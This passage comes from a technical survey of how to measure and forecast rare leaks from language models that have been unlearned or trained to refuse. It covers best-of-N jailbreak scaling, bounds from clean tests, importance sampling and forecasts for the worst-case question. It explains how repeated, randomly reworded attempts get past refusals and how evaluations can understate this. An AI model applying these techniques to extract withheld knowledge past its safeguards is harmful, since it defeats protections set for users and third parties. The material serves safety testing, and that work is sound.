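These results don't depend on the faulty proof. Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive attack needed fewer queries than their formula requires, but this doesn't prove the formula, because a better attack might. The researchers also estimated leak rates with methods that tend to give values that are too low, so an attacker may need fewer queries than a developer expects. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, adds that real services can leak in ways the estimates miss, for example through response times.

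The practical advice is more reliable than the exact formula. A company that claims to have removed knowledge from a model should test all the output it shows users, including any probabilities or reasoning displayed with the answers.

### What the attacker already knows

The main objection to measuring total learning is that the result depends on the attacker as well as the model. Suppose a model states the author's birthplace outright and the attacker believes it. The leakage is 10 bits for someone who gave that town a one-in-a-thousand chance, 2 bits for someone choosing among four towns, and 0.15 bits for someone who was already 90% sure. A developer therefore can't give a single leakage figure for a model without specifying the attacker's prior knowledge.

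The choice of attackers also affects the guarantee, because information censorship protects only against those in the developer's collection. If the developer adds the person who started at one in a thousand to a collection that contained only people choosing among four towns, the largest possible leakage rises from 2 bits to 10. Random refusal must then answer only a fifth as many requests. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its limit holds whatever the attacker already knows.

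Glukhov and colleagues see the dependence as an advantage because the measure then captures only the risk that the model adds. If a procedure is in every textbook and the attacker has read one, a model that repeats it adds little risk. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction using salaries. Someone who knows a person's job title can often guess the salary range, and even perfect privacy cannot prevent that. Differential privacy limits only what the model leaks beyond this guess.

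This reply is convincing for hazardous knowledge, where the developer wants to know whether the model makes harm more likely, but even there bits are an imperfect measure of danger. An expert who considers two methods equally likely to work and learns which one does gains 1 bit. A beginner who learns the same fact from a starting belief of one in a thousand gains about 10 bits, but may still lack the skill to use it. A developer would need to test several kinds of attacker and give particular weight to those who lack only one piece of information.

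The reply is weaker for privacy and copyright, because the harm there lies partly in the output itself. People who ask a company to delete their address want the model to stop giving it out, even to a neighbour who already knows it. A model that prints a copyrighted novel has copied it, even if the reader owns the book. A tester therefore still has to count leaks in these cases.

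## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of attempts

For a single question with residual probability p, the chance that N answers are all clean is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks by the same factor with every extra answer. Most published curves average the chance of a leak over many questions, and this average rises much more slowly. On TOFU, 20.6% of the NPO model's single answers leak. If every question had that probability, at least one of 16 answers would leak on 97.5% of questions, but Reisizadeh and colleagues measured 55.8%.

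The reason is that some questions leak far more easily than others. Suppose a test has two questions, one with p = 0.1 and one with p = 0.0001. The last column shows what would happen if both had p = 0.05, roughly their average.

| Attempts N | p = 0.1 | p = 0.0001 | Average of the two | Both at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
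| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

By the hundredth attempt the easy question has almost certainly leaked, and the next 900 attempts add only five points. A tester who stopped at 1,000 might conclude that leakage had levelled off at 55%, although the harder question would probably leak within the next 10,000 attempts. A tester who averaged the two probabilities before applying the formula would overestimate leakage, expecting near-certain leaks after 100 attempts.

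### How a power law arises

After N attempts, questions with p well above 1/N have almost certainly leaked, and questions with p well below 1/N almost certainly have not. The share of questions that are still clean is therefore close to the share with p below about 1/N, so the later part of the curve depends on how many questions have very small probabilities. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the clean share is exactly 1/(N + 1), and ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many clean questions. If small values are more common than that, the clean share falls more slowly, often as a power law:

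clean share ≈ C × N^(−b),

where C is a constant. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the clean share.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of questions near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). They also proved the converse under mild conditions. When b is below 1, this density grows without limit as p approaches zero, which means that many questions have a very small but nonzero p.

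They checked the explanation against two existing datasets, one of small Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems and one of several companies' chatbots responding to 159 requests they should have refused. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula for one question predicts, while the average usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded on that model within the sampling budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the fall in the average.

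Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why the spread of probabilities that produces a power law is so common. People who design benchmarks choose problems with a wide range of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to publish a neat pattern than a messy one. Neither reason has much to do with how language models work, so a forget set compiled from deletion requests may not produce a power law.

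### Best-of-N sampling in 2024

If the power law held, a tester could measure it with few attempts and forecast the result of many. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried this on the leading chatbots of the time, with up to 10,000 text attempts at each of the 159 requests. Every attempt presented the same request in a slightly different, randomly altered form. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The 10,000-attempt figure was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They fitted the results with

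−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b).

When the success rate is near 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so the equation is nearly the same power law as before. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a *b* of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts divide the left side by 1.9. *b* was similar for many of the models, but *a* varied widely.

Hughes and colleagues then fitted the curve to only the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and sound. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates. The models tested are now several generations old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest, but later work has built on the fit and questioned it.

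### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that fitting a straight line to the logarithms of such data is a poor way to forecast. The points come from the same samples, so their errors tend to be correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The power law also holds only for large N, so the slope fitted at small N may not hold at larger N. With no more than 100 samples per problem, the straight-line forecasts often exceeded 100%. The growth rate γ that Reisizadeh and colleagues report for leak@k has the same weaknesses, because they fit it to values computed from a single set of 200 answers.

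Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how p varies between problems. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1 depending on two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many values of p lie close to zero, and at large N the clean share falls as N^(−α). They also take most of their samples from the problems with the fewest successes so far, because easy problems barely affect a forecast at large N. Their forecasts were closer than those of the older methods to the results of 10,000 real samples per problem.

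Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied the Beta distribution to refusals. Their method has three steps:

1. Make 100 attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most likely.
3. Take the share of requests that are still clean after 100 attempts and multiply it by (100/N)^α.

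If 20% of requests were clean after 100 attempts and α were 0.3, the method would predict 10% after 1,000 attempts and 5% after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of attack, model and scorer. Their forecasts of the success rate for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the errors in its table average 1.66.) The comparison method, which used each request's observed success rate as p in the formula for one question, was off by 12.04 points on average. Its error was large because it sets p = 0 for a request with no success in 100 attempts, and so predicts that the request will never succeed, however large N becomes.

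The method can also estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues estimated that three of the combinations would reach a 95% success rate after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. A developer could use the same calculation to decide how many attempts to allow each user.

These results are good, but they cover at most a tenfold extrapolation, and nine of the 12 forecasts for 1,000 attempts were too low. In the worst case, the method predicted a leak rate of 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. The forecast therefore overstated the share of requests with no leak by about half, at 17.5% instead of 11.4%.

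The number of questions also affects the error. When Feng and colleagues used 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. TOFU's 400 forget questions should be plenty by this standard, but they concern only 20 authors, and a model that leaks one answer about an author may well leak others.

Because α controls how fast success grows, the result of one attempt can be a poor guide to the result of many. Feng and colleagues found one attack that did worse than another at the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. (In one passage they write that a small α means fast growth, but their own formula implies the reverse.)

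### Evidence against a fixed exponent

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that no fixed exponent exists. Biroli made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on small open models and measured the exponent separately at each stage of the curve. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000, without settling. Biroli attributes this to the logarithm of p following roughly a bell curve across requests. Extremely small values of p are then rarer than a Beta distribution implies, so the clean share falls faster and faster as N grows.

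An exponent measured over the first 100 attempts would then be too small for later attempts, and the forecast would make the language model look safer than it is. This is consistent with the results of Hughes et al. and Feng et al., whose forecasts were both too low. Biroli fitted several statistical models to the first 100 attempts and extrapolated them to 10,000. Biroli's own five-parameter model's estimate of the clean share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta distribution's was off by 1.7 on one language model and almost 2 on another. A plain power law was off by a factor of between 1.4 and 20, depending on the language model and how strictly the scorer judged success.

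The exponent for leakage from unlearned models also rises with k. For NPO on TOFU, it is 0.17 between k = 1 and k = 2 and 0.27 between k = 64 and k = 128. This is consistent with a Beta distribution, whose exponent also rises at first. One with α = 0.25 and β = 0.96 reproduces all eight of NPO's published leak@k values to within about a percentage point. Leakage from the unlearning method LoUK is harder to forecast because its exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.39 and is still increasing steeply at k = 128. Extrapolating with the published γ gives 64% leakage after 1,000 answers, while extrapolating at the latest rate gives 82%.

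Researchers also disagree about what happens to the curve after many attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that strong attacks on weaker models turn the power law into much faster exponential growth. They attribute this to a minimum chance of success that even the safest requests retain. Biroli attributes the speed-up to small datasets. Once only the hardest request is left, the average follows that request's exponential curve. In the example with two questions, this happens after about 100 attempts.

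Biroli tested this explanation on random subsets of the 400 requests. The speed-up came later in larger subsets, as it should if dataset size is the cause. This is good evidence that the explanation holds for Biroli's own data, but it does not show that strong attacks never create a minimum chance of success.

What a developer can conclude from the final speed-up depends on what the test questions represent. If they are a sample from a large subject such as computer security, the speed-up is little guide to the rest of the subject, which will contain harder questions than any in the sample. If the forget set is a fixed list of 400 facts and the test covers them all, the speed-up is real, and the hardest fact will leak at a rate set by its own p.

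### When attempts are not independent

All these forecasts assume that attempts are independent and have the same p. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which each attempt builds on the results of earlier ones. An attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer attempts than these forecasts predict, but a company that blocks an account after a few suspicious requests ends the series early.

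Attempts can also be dependent because they share a wording. Biroli points out that repeated answers to one wording all have that wording's chance of success. Suppose that one in ten ways of asking for an invented author's birthplace leaks it 20% of the time, and the rest never do. The average p is 0.02. If 100 people each ask in their own words, there is an 87% chance that at least one sees the birthplace. If a tester picks one wording at random and samples 100 answers to it, the chance is only 10%, because nine times out of ten the tester has picked a wording that never leaks.

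The leak@k results on TOFU use one wording per question, so they may understate what people would see if they asked in other ways.

Varying the wording also weakens the protection of greedy decoding, because each new wording has its own greedy answer. When Hughes and colleagues set the temperature to zero and kept varying the wording of requests, the final success rate fell by between 0.7 and 27.7 points, depending on the model. A company that served only greedy answers would therefore need to test many wordings before promising that a fact will not appear.

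At temperature 1, text prompts that had already succeeded did so again in only about 30% of new samples. Whether a prompt produces a leak depends on both its wording and the random draw, so a test that varies only one of them can miss leaks.

### From refusals to removed knowledge

The best-of-N studies all measured refusals. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so an attempt succeeds whenever the refusal fails. If unlearning has removed a fact, the model can only guess it. Results on refusals may therefore be a poor predictor of how often unlearned models leak.

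Some of the mathematics should carry over, because it depends on how p is spread across questions and not on why p is small. Schaeffer and colleagues found power laws both for refused requests and for mathematics problems, where models fail because they lack the ability. The exponent and the level at which the curve ends may not carry over.

Feng and colleagues describe in an appendix what happens if some requests can never succeed. If a share π of them has p = 0, the success rate becomes

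(1 − π) × (1 − C × N^(−α)),

which levels off at 1 − π. If unlearning had removed 40% of the facts so completely that the model could not even guess them, leakage would never pass 60%, however many answers an attacker drew.

A model that lacks the knowledge doesn't always show such a ceiling. The retrained TOFU model can only guess about the 20 authors, yet its exponent is still rising at k = 128. In the tests on unseen novels, by contrast, chance matches with long passages were so improbable that a million attempts would make no practical difference. A curve for removed knowledge should therefore level off when the answer is too long to guess, and keep rising when it is something guessable, like a town or a year.

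Guessing also limits what a very large number of attempts can show. The difference in leakage between the original TOFU model and the retrained one peaked at 28.3 percentage points at k = 32 and had narrowed to 26.4 by k = 128. If leakage from both models keeps rising towards 100%, the difference will eventually disappear. For facts that are easy to guess, a few dozen attempts may therefore distinguish remembered answers from lucky guesses better than ten thousand would.

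Among the unlearned models, RULE's curve comes closest to having a ceiling. If its leak rate of 0.1% per answer were the same for every question, 128 answers would produce a leak on about 12% of the questions, but the measured share is 4.1%. The leaks must therefore be concentrated on a few questions. For the others, p may be practically zero, or it may just be too small for a leak to show up in the 200 answers that the researchers drew for each question.

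Nobody appears to have tested whether forecasting methods developed for refusals work on unlearned models. Reisizadeh and colleagues come closest, but they fit their curve to the same range of k they measured, so they don't test a forecast. A direct test on an unlearned model and a retrained one would be to fit a Beta distribution and Biroli's model to 100 answers per question, forecast the leakage at 10,000 answers, and then generate 10,000 answers to check the forecast. TOFU's 400 questions would require four million answers per model. At the speeds Reisizadeh and colleagues report for a small model, generating them would take about eight hours and scoring them about 25 hours.

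## How small a leak probability testing can establish

Forecasts start from leaks that a tester has already seen. A developer who has removed a fact well may see no leaks, and then has to work out what that result proves.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester draws n answers to one question and none of them leaks. A model with residual probability p passes this test with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

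p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of n independently sampled answers leaks the knowledge, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a leak per answer is about 3/n. A model with a higher leak probability would have leaked at least once in more than 95% of such tests. After 1,000 clean answers, the leak probability could still be as high as 0.3%.

At p = 0.3%, an attacker who also draws 1,000 answers has a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. The tester therefore has to draw many more answers than the attacker. The table shows roughly how many clean answers the tester needs for one question.

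| Accepted chance of a leak | Attacker draws 10 | Attacker draws 1,000 | Attacker draws 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43 | 4,300 | 430,000 |
| 10% | 280 | 28,000 | 2.8 million |
| 1% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 30 million |

Sampling 300,000 answers to each of TOFU's 400 forget questions would produce 120 million answers. At the speeds Reisizadeh and colleagues report for a small model, generating them would take about ten days and scoring them about a month.

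A model can also meet the developer's standard and still fail the test. If p is one in 100,000, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of getting a leak, a risk the developer accepts. But 300,000 test answers would include at least one leak 95% of the time. For the model to have a 90% chance of passing, p would have to be about one in 2.8 million.

Developers whose model fails the test may be tempted to run it again. A model that leaks on average once in 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of passing a 1,000-answer test, and a 90% chance of passing at least once in five separate runs. The bound holds only if the tester fixes the number of answers in advance and counts every run.

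If all 400 questions stay clean, the 3/n bound covers every one of them with 95% confidence, because any question with a larger p would probably have leaked at least once. If some questions leak, the tester can't apply this bound to all the clean ones at once, because if every question had p = 3/n, about 20 of the 400 would still stay clean by chance. A bound that covers all the clean questions at once is about 9/n, so the tester needs three times as many answers to establish the same limit.

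The scorer matters as well. If it catches only half of the leaks, the true bound is 6/n.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this kind of bound to errors on school mathematics. For a model that made no errors in one million evaluated answers, the paper gives an upper limit of 0.00053%, or 5.3 in a million. This is higher than 3/n because it comes from a two-sided 99% confidence interval.

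### Bounds for leaks and for graded scores

Most tests are not perfectly clean. For answers that either leak or don't, Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If S of the n answers leak, the upper bound is the value of p at which S or fewer leaks would occur with probability α, the accepted chance of error. In their notation it is

B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S),

where B is a quantile of the beta distribution. With S = 0 this reduces to 1 − α^(1/n), the formula for a clean test. With 1,024 answers and α = 0.05, the bound is about 0.3% after no leaks and 0.46% after one. Scholten and colleagues set α to 0.01, which raises the bound for a clean test to 0.45%.

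Some scores are graded, such as the share of the true answer's words that a model repeats. The tester then wants to limit the probability that an answer scores above some threshold x. Scholten and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed:

P(score > x) ≤ (share of sampled answers above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

The second term remains even if no answer scored above x. With 1,024 answers it is 3.8% at α = 0.05 and 4.7% at α = 0.01, so this test can't show that the leak probability is below those values. Reducing the term to 0.1% takes about 1.5 million answers, compared with 3,000 clean ones for the yes-or-no bound.

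The graded bound is weaker because it holds for every threshold at once. A tester who cares about only one threshold can choose it before sampling, count every answer that scores above it as a leak, and use the Clopper–Pearson bound instead.

For quick comparisons during development, Scholten and colleagues suggest a score that carries no guarantee: the average leakage plus twice its standard deviation. A model that leaks completely in 1 of 1,000 answers on average, and not at all in the rest, has a true score of about 0.064, mostly from the standard deviation. But 37% of samples of 1,000 answers would contain no leak and give a score of zero.

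None of these bounds separates memory from guessing, and comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one also takes many answers. If the retrained model guesses a birth year correctly in 2% of its answers and the unlearned model gives the correct year in 2.1%, the tester needs about 300,000 answers from each model to detect the difference with 80% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

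### One bound for each prompt

Each bound from Scholten and colleagues holds for one fixed prompt. They acknowledge that they can't assess a model's answers to every possible input and suggest extending the analysis to inputs that differ slightly from the tested one.

Slight differences in wording can greatly change the probability of an unwanted answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 requests that chatbots should refuse, 25 times each, without trying to get past any safeguard. For one request, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would comply with the original wording five times in a trillion and with one of the rewordings 1.5 times in a thousand. For another request, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. When they sampled answers to the rewordings with the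 highest estimates, unwanted answers did appear sooner. A million clean answers to either original wording would not have revealed the higher probability for its rewording.

These were refusals, and a model that has lost a fact may be less sensitive to wording. A tester can allow for wording by drawing a new wording at random for each answer. If n such answers are clean, 3/n is an upper limit on the average leak probability across all the wordings the tester could have drawn. A rare wording could still produce leaks often, and the average may be different for people who phrase their questions differently.

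### Computing the probability of an exact text

A tester who can see token probabilities can calculate the probability of a rare text instead of waiting for it to appear. Hayes and colleagues feed the known text into the model and adjust the token probabilities for temperature and for any cut-off such as top-k, which may set some of them to zero. At each position, they then read off the probability of the token that comes next in the text. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log probability of the whole continuation.

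This takes a single pass through the text. If the tester keeps the value for each position, the same pass gives the result for any other split of the text into prompt and continuation.

The check on Wikipedia passages supported the method, but 1,000 continuations of each passage can only confirm probabilities large enough to produce a few copies. Much smaller values, such as the one in ten quadrillion that Cooper and colleagues computed for a passage from an unseen novel, would take more samples to check than anyone could draw, so the tester has to rely on the multiplication.

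Computing the probability of one chosen sentence underestimates the leak when the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model can reveal an invented author's birthplace in 200 different sentences, each with probability one in 100,000. The tester who checks one of them measures one in 100,000, but the chance that an answer reveals the birthplace is one in 500.

Listing every near match to a continuation quickly becomes impractical as more tokens are allowed to differ. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, with a 50-token continuation and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 1.6 million ways to replace one token and about 1.25 trillion ways to replace two. (The paper gives 39.2 million for two, but its formula gives the larger number.) They know of no way to compute the probability of near matches in a single pass, so they suggest sampling continuations and counting those that are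 close enough. The number of samples then again limits how small a probability the test can establish.

The probability of one exact text is a lower bound on the probability of a leak, because the model may also reveal the same information in other words. A high value proves that the model can reveal the text, but the information may still be there when the value is low. The method works well for a long passage that a company has promised not to reproduce word for word, since the exact text matters in that case, but it is much less suited to a fact such as a birthplace, which can be stated in many ways.

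### Sampling from a model that leaks more often

Importance sampling can measure rare leaks in any wording with far fewer answers. The tester makes a modified copy of the model that leaks more often, samples from the copy and corrects for the difference. Each leaking answer counts with the weight

P(answer | original model) / P(answer | modified model),

and the average weight over all samples, counting clean answers as zero, estimates p.

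Suppose the model under test leaks a birthplace with probability 0.0001, always in the same sentence, and the modified copy produces that sentence with probability 0.2. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 leak. Each leak has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. With 500 answers from the model under test, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing any leak.

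Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five small open models, using 313 requests that chatbots should refuse. They compared its estimates with those from ordinary sampling, which used 10,000 answers to each request. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

Among the ordinary answers, greedy testing also missed most of the requests that could produce an unwanted answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave an unwanted greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but it gave at least one unwanted answer to 74% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled per request. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

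Even 10,000 answers give only a rough estimate of how often a rare event occurs. If ten of them are unwanted, the estimate is one in 1,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. (The paper misprints the upper end as 0.18 in 1,000.) Some of the disagreement between the two methods may therefore come from chance variation in the ordinary samples.

Importance sampling can underestimate the probability of a leak. The estimate is right on average only if the copy can produce every leaking answer that the original can. If the copy seldom produces some kind of leak, most estimates will miss it and come out too low. The method also requires access to the weights, so an outside tester who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't use it.

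For unlearning, a developer often already has a suitable copy, the model from before the edit. It outputs the removed fact much more often, but it may use different words from the edited model, which would make the estimate noisy.

### Forecasting the most revealing question

Even with exact values of p for a thousand questions, a company can't test everything that millions of users will ask. The best-of-N forecasts extrapolate to more attempts at the same questions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to more questions. Their method has four steps:

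1. For each test question, estimate the probability that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For a leak, this is p.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test questions that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of questions expected after release. The score there is −(log n + b) / a, and p = exp(−exp(−score)) converts it back to a probability. (The paper prints the b with the wrong sign.)

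The result is a forecast of p for the most revealing of n questions. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

Let p be the probability that an answer to the most revealing question leaks the removed knowledge. If −log p follows a power law in the number of questions, every tenfold increase in questions multiplies it by the same factor. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000, so that −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. It should then fall to about 2.7 for 10,000 questions, or one leak in 460 answers, and to about 1.8 for 100,000, or one in 60. A test of 1,000 questions with no leak probability above one in 10,000 can therefore point to a serious leak after release.

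Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests that Claude models of the time should have refused. They used 100 to 1,000 test questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so a minority must have missed by a factor far greater than 50. A simpler model that assumes all the scores follow a bell curve was off by a factor of about 250.

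For a safety claim, the direction of a forecast's error also matters. The method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while the simpler model did so in 72% and tended to be too low by a larger amount. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time, so their forecasts tend to be cautious.

The paper also forecasts the chance of at least one unwanted answer when each of up to 500,000 questions receives one sampled answer. This setup is closer to what a company experiences after release, and the chance can be high even if no single question is very likely to produce an unwanted answer. Forecasts from 1,000 test questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler model.

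Most of these tests used the probability of one exact text, which misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each question and counted those that contained a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5. But sampling 100 answers works only if the most revealing questions leak fairly often. On a well-unlearned model with p near one in 10,000, almost every count would be zero, so the tester could not fit a line. The tester would need to estimate the probabilities with importance sampling, a use that Angell and colleagues propose for their method.

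The forecast also assumes that the test questions resemble the later ones. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of questions, and they warn that attackers may adapt and that users may use a model in new ways. Feng and colleagues give a similar warning about their best-of-N forecasts. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case on unseen questions, but they divided 7,725 rewordings at random into test and later sets. Most requests would therefore have had versions in both sets, so the later questions would resemble the test questions much more than new users' questions would.

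### Probabilities below one in 100,000

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. They estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice on random prompts, using greedy decoding so that the only randomness was in the prompt. They point out that if the true probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always give an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

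"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested ways to estimate the probability that a model outputs a given token on random prompts. The tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured using about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Some methods used importance sampling, searching for prompts that made the token more likely. Others fitted a distribution to the model's internal values or token scores on ordinary prompts and extended it to values too rare to observe. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better overall.

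That ranking depended on a correction to each method's results. Wu and Hilton made it because many estimates were zero, which their error measure can't handle. The correction used the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with an error measure that accepts estimates of zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the best older extrapolation method usually overestimated. Their own method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did better in most comparisons when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older extrapolation method did better because it erred on the high side. A developer claiming that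 knowledge is gone has good reason to prefer overestimates.

Parulekar and Liu's method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If one case in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, then one in a million reaches the sixth, and each step needs only a modest number of samples. The levels measure the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. The method works on internal values, and they tested it on models with at most four layers.

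In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to hosted models, using only prompts and answers. They measured excessively long answers on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 answers for an estimate. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers say their results are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

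This method suits length because answers can be too long by different amounts. An answer about a birthplace usually either names the town or doesn't, so a tester who sees only text has no intermediate levels to measure. If the host shows token probabilities, they could provide those levels.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers a general framework for finding rare outputs and estimating their probabilities, and describes the field as in its infancy.

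## Whether an attacker can recognise the right answer

The scorers that count leaks have access to the correct answer. When Reisizadeh and colleagues use a language model as a judge, they give it the question, the correct answer and the response, so it only has to compare them. An attacker doesn't have the correct answer, so a response that the tester records as a leak may be one of many candidates to the attacker.

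*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) counts an attack as successful if the right answer is among B candidates. The paper describes three situations that justify this. The attacker may be able to test each candidate, as with a password. The attacker may be able to act on all of them at once, for example by writing to every candidate email address. Or the "attacker" may be the person the data describes, who already knows the answer and doesn't want the model to produce it at all. Outside these situations, a list that contains the right answer may be of little use.

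### When checking is cheap and certain

An attacker who can check every answer can discard the wrong ones, so their chance of success is the chance of at least one leak in N attempts. For example, a login page immediately accepts or rejects a password, and the proof checker Lean does the same for a formal proof.

If an attacker can recognise the right answer, leak counts can make a model look safer than it is, because the attacker can keep sampling answers long after a test of 128 has stopped. A strict scorer also marks near misses as clean, such as an answer that gets one digit of an invented author's seven-digit phone number wrong. But only 63 numbers differ from that answer in a single digit, and the right one is among them.

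The check may limit the number of tries. Suppose a model has produced 1,000 different passwords, one of them right, and the account locks after ten attempts. An attacker who can't tell which passwords are more likely to be right has a 1% chance of getting in. The limit on login attempts protects the account, even though the model has leaked the password.

A check that sometimes rejects right answers mostly slows the attacker down. If it rejects half of them at random, the attacker needs twice as many samples. Brown and colleagues found that official tests rejected known correct solutions to 35 of 122 programming problems. A check that accepts wrong answers is a bigger problem for the attacker, because drawing more samples doesn't help.

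### When the check passes some wrong answers

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.001, and a verifier passes every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Among 10,000 answers, about 10 are right and 9,990 are wrong. The verifier passes the 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so the attacker has ten false answers for each true one. In general,

share of passed answers that are right = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f),

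where t is the share of right answers that the verifier passes and f is the share of wrong answers that it passes. N does not appear in the formula. A million answers would give the attacker about 1,000 right answers and 10,000 wrong ones, in the same proportion. The table assumes that t is 100%.

| Residual probability p | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 91% | 100% |
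| 0.001 | 9% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 9% | 100% |

Incomplete unlearning therefore protects better against an attacker whose verifier makes mistakes. If unlearning lowers p from 0.01 to 0.0001, an attacker with a perfect verifier needs 100 times as many answers but still succeeds eventually. With a verifier that passes 1% of wrong answers, the chance that a passed answer is right falls from one in two to one in a hundred, however many answers the attacker samples.

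Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in programming tasks. They let models keep writing programs until one passed a benchmark's basic tests, then ran a much fuller set of tests on that program. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the basic tests but failed the full ones. As a result, several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by the stronger model GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

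The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the calculation did not count the computing used. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. More attempts made the result worse because models solved the easy tasks early, and on the hard tasks that remained, a passing program was more likely to be faulty. For some models this effect was weak, and the best number of attempts was much higher.

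For an attacker, the penalty is the loss from acting on a wrong answer. For example, an attacker might be looking for an invented author's secret ink recipe, where each candidate takes a day to mix and test. If one answer in 1,000 is right, testing answers at random takes 1,000 days on average, or nearly three years. A language model that passes the right recipe but screens out 99% of wrong ones cuts this to about 11 days. The same model is nearly useless to someone who can act only once, because ten out of eleven recipes it passes are wrong. Acting on one would be worthwhile only if the loss from a mistake were less than a tenth of the gain from success.

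### When the attacker can only count
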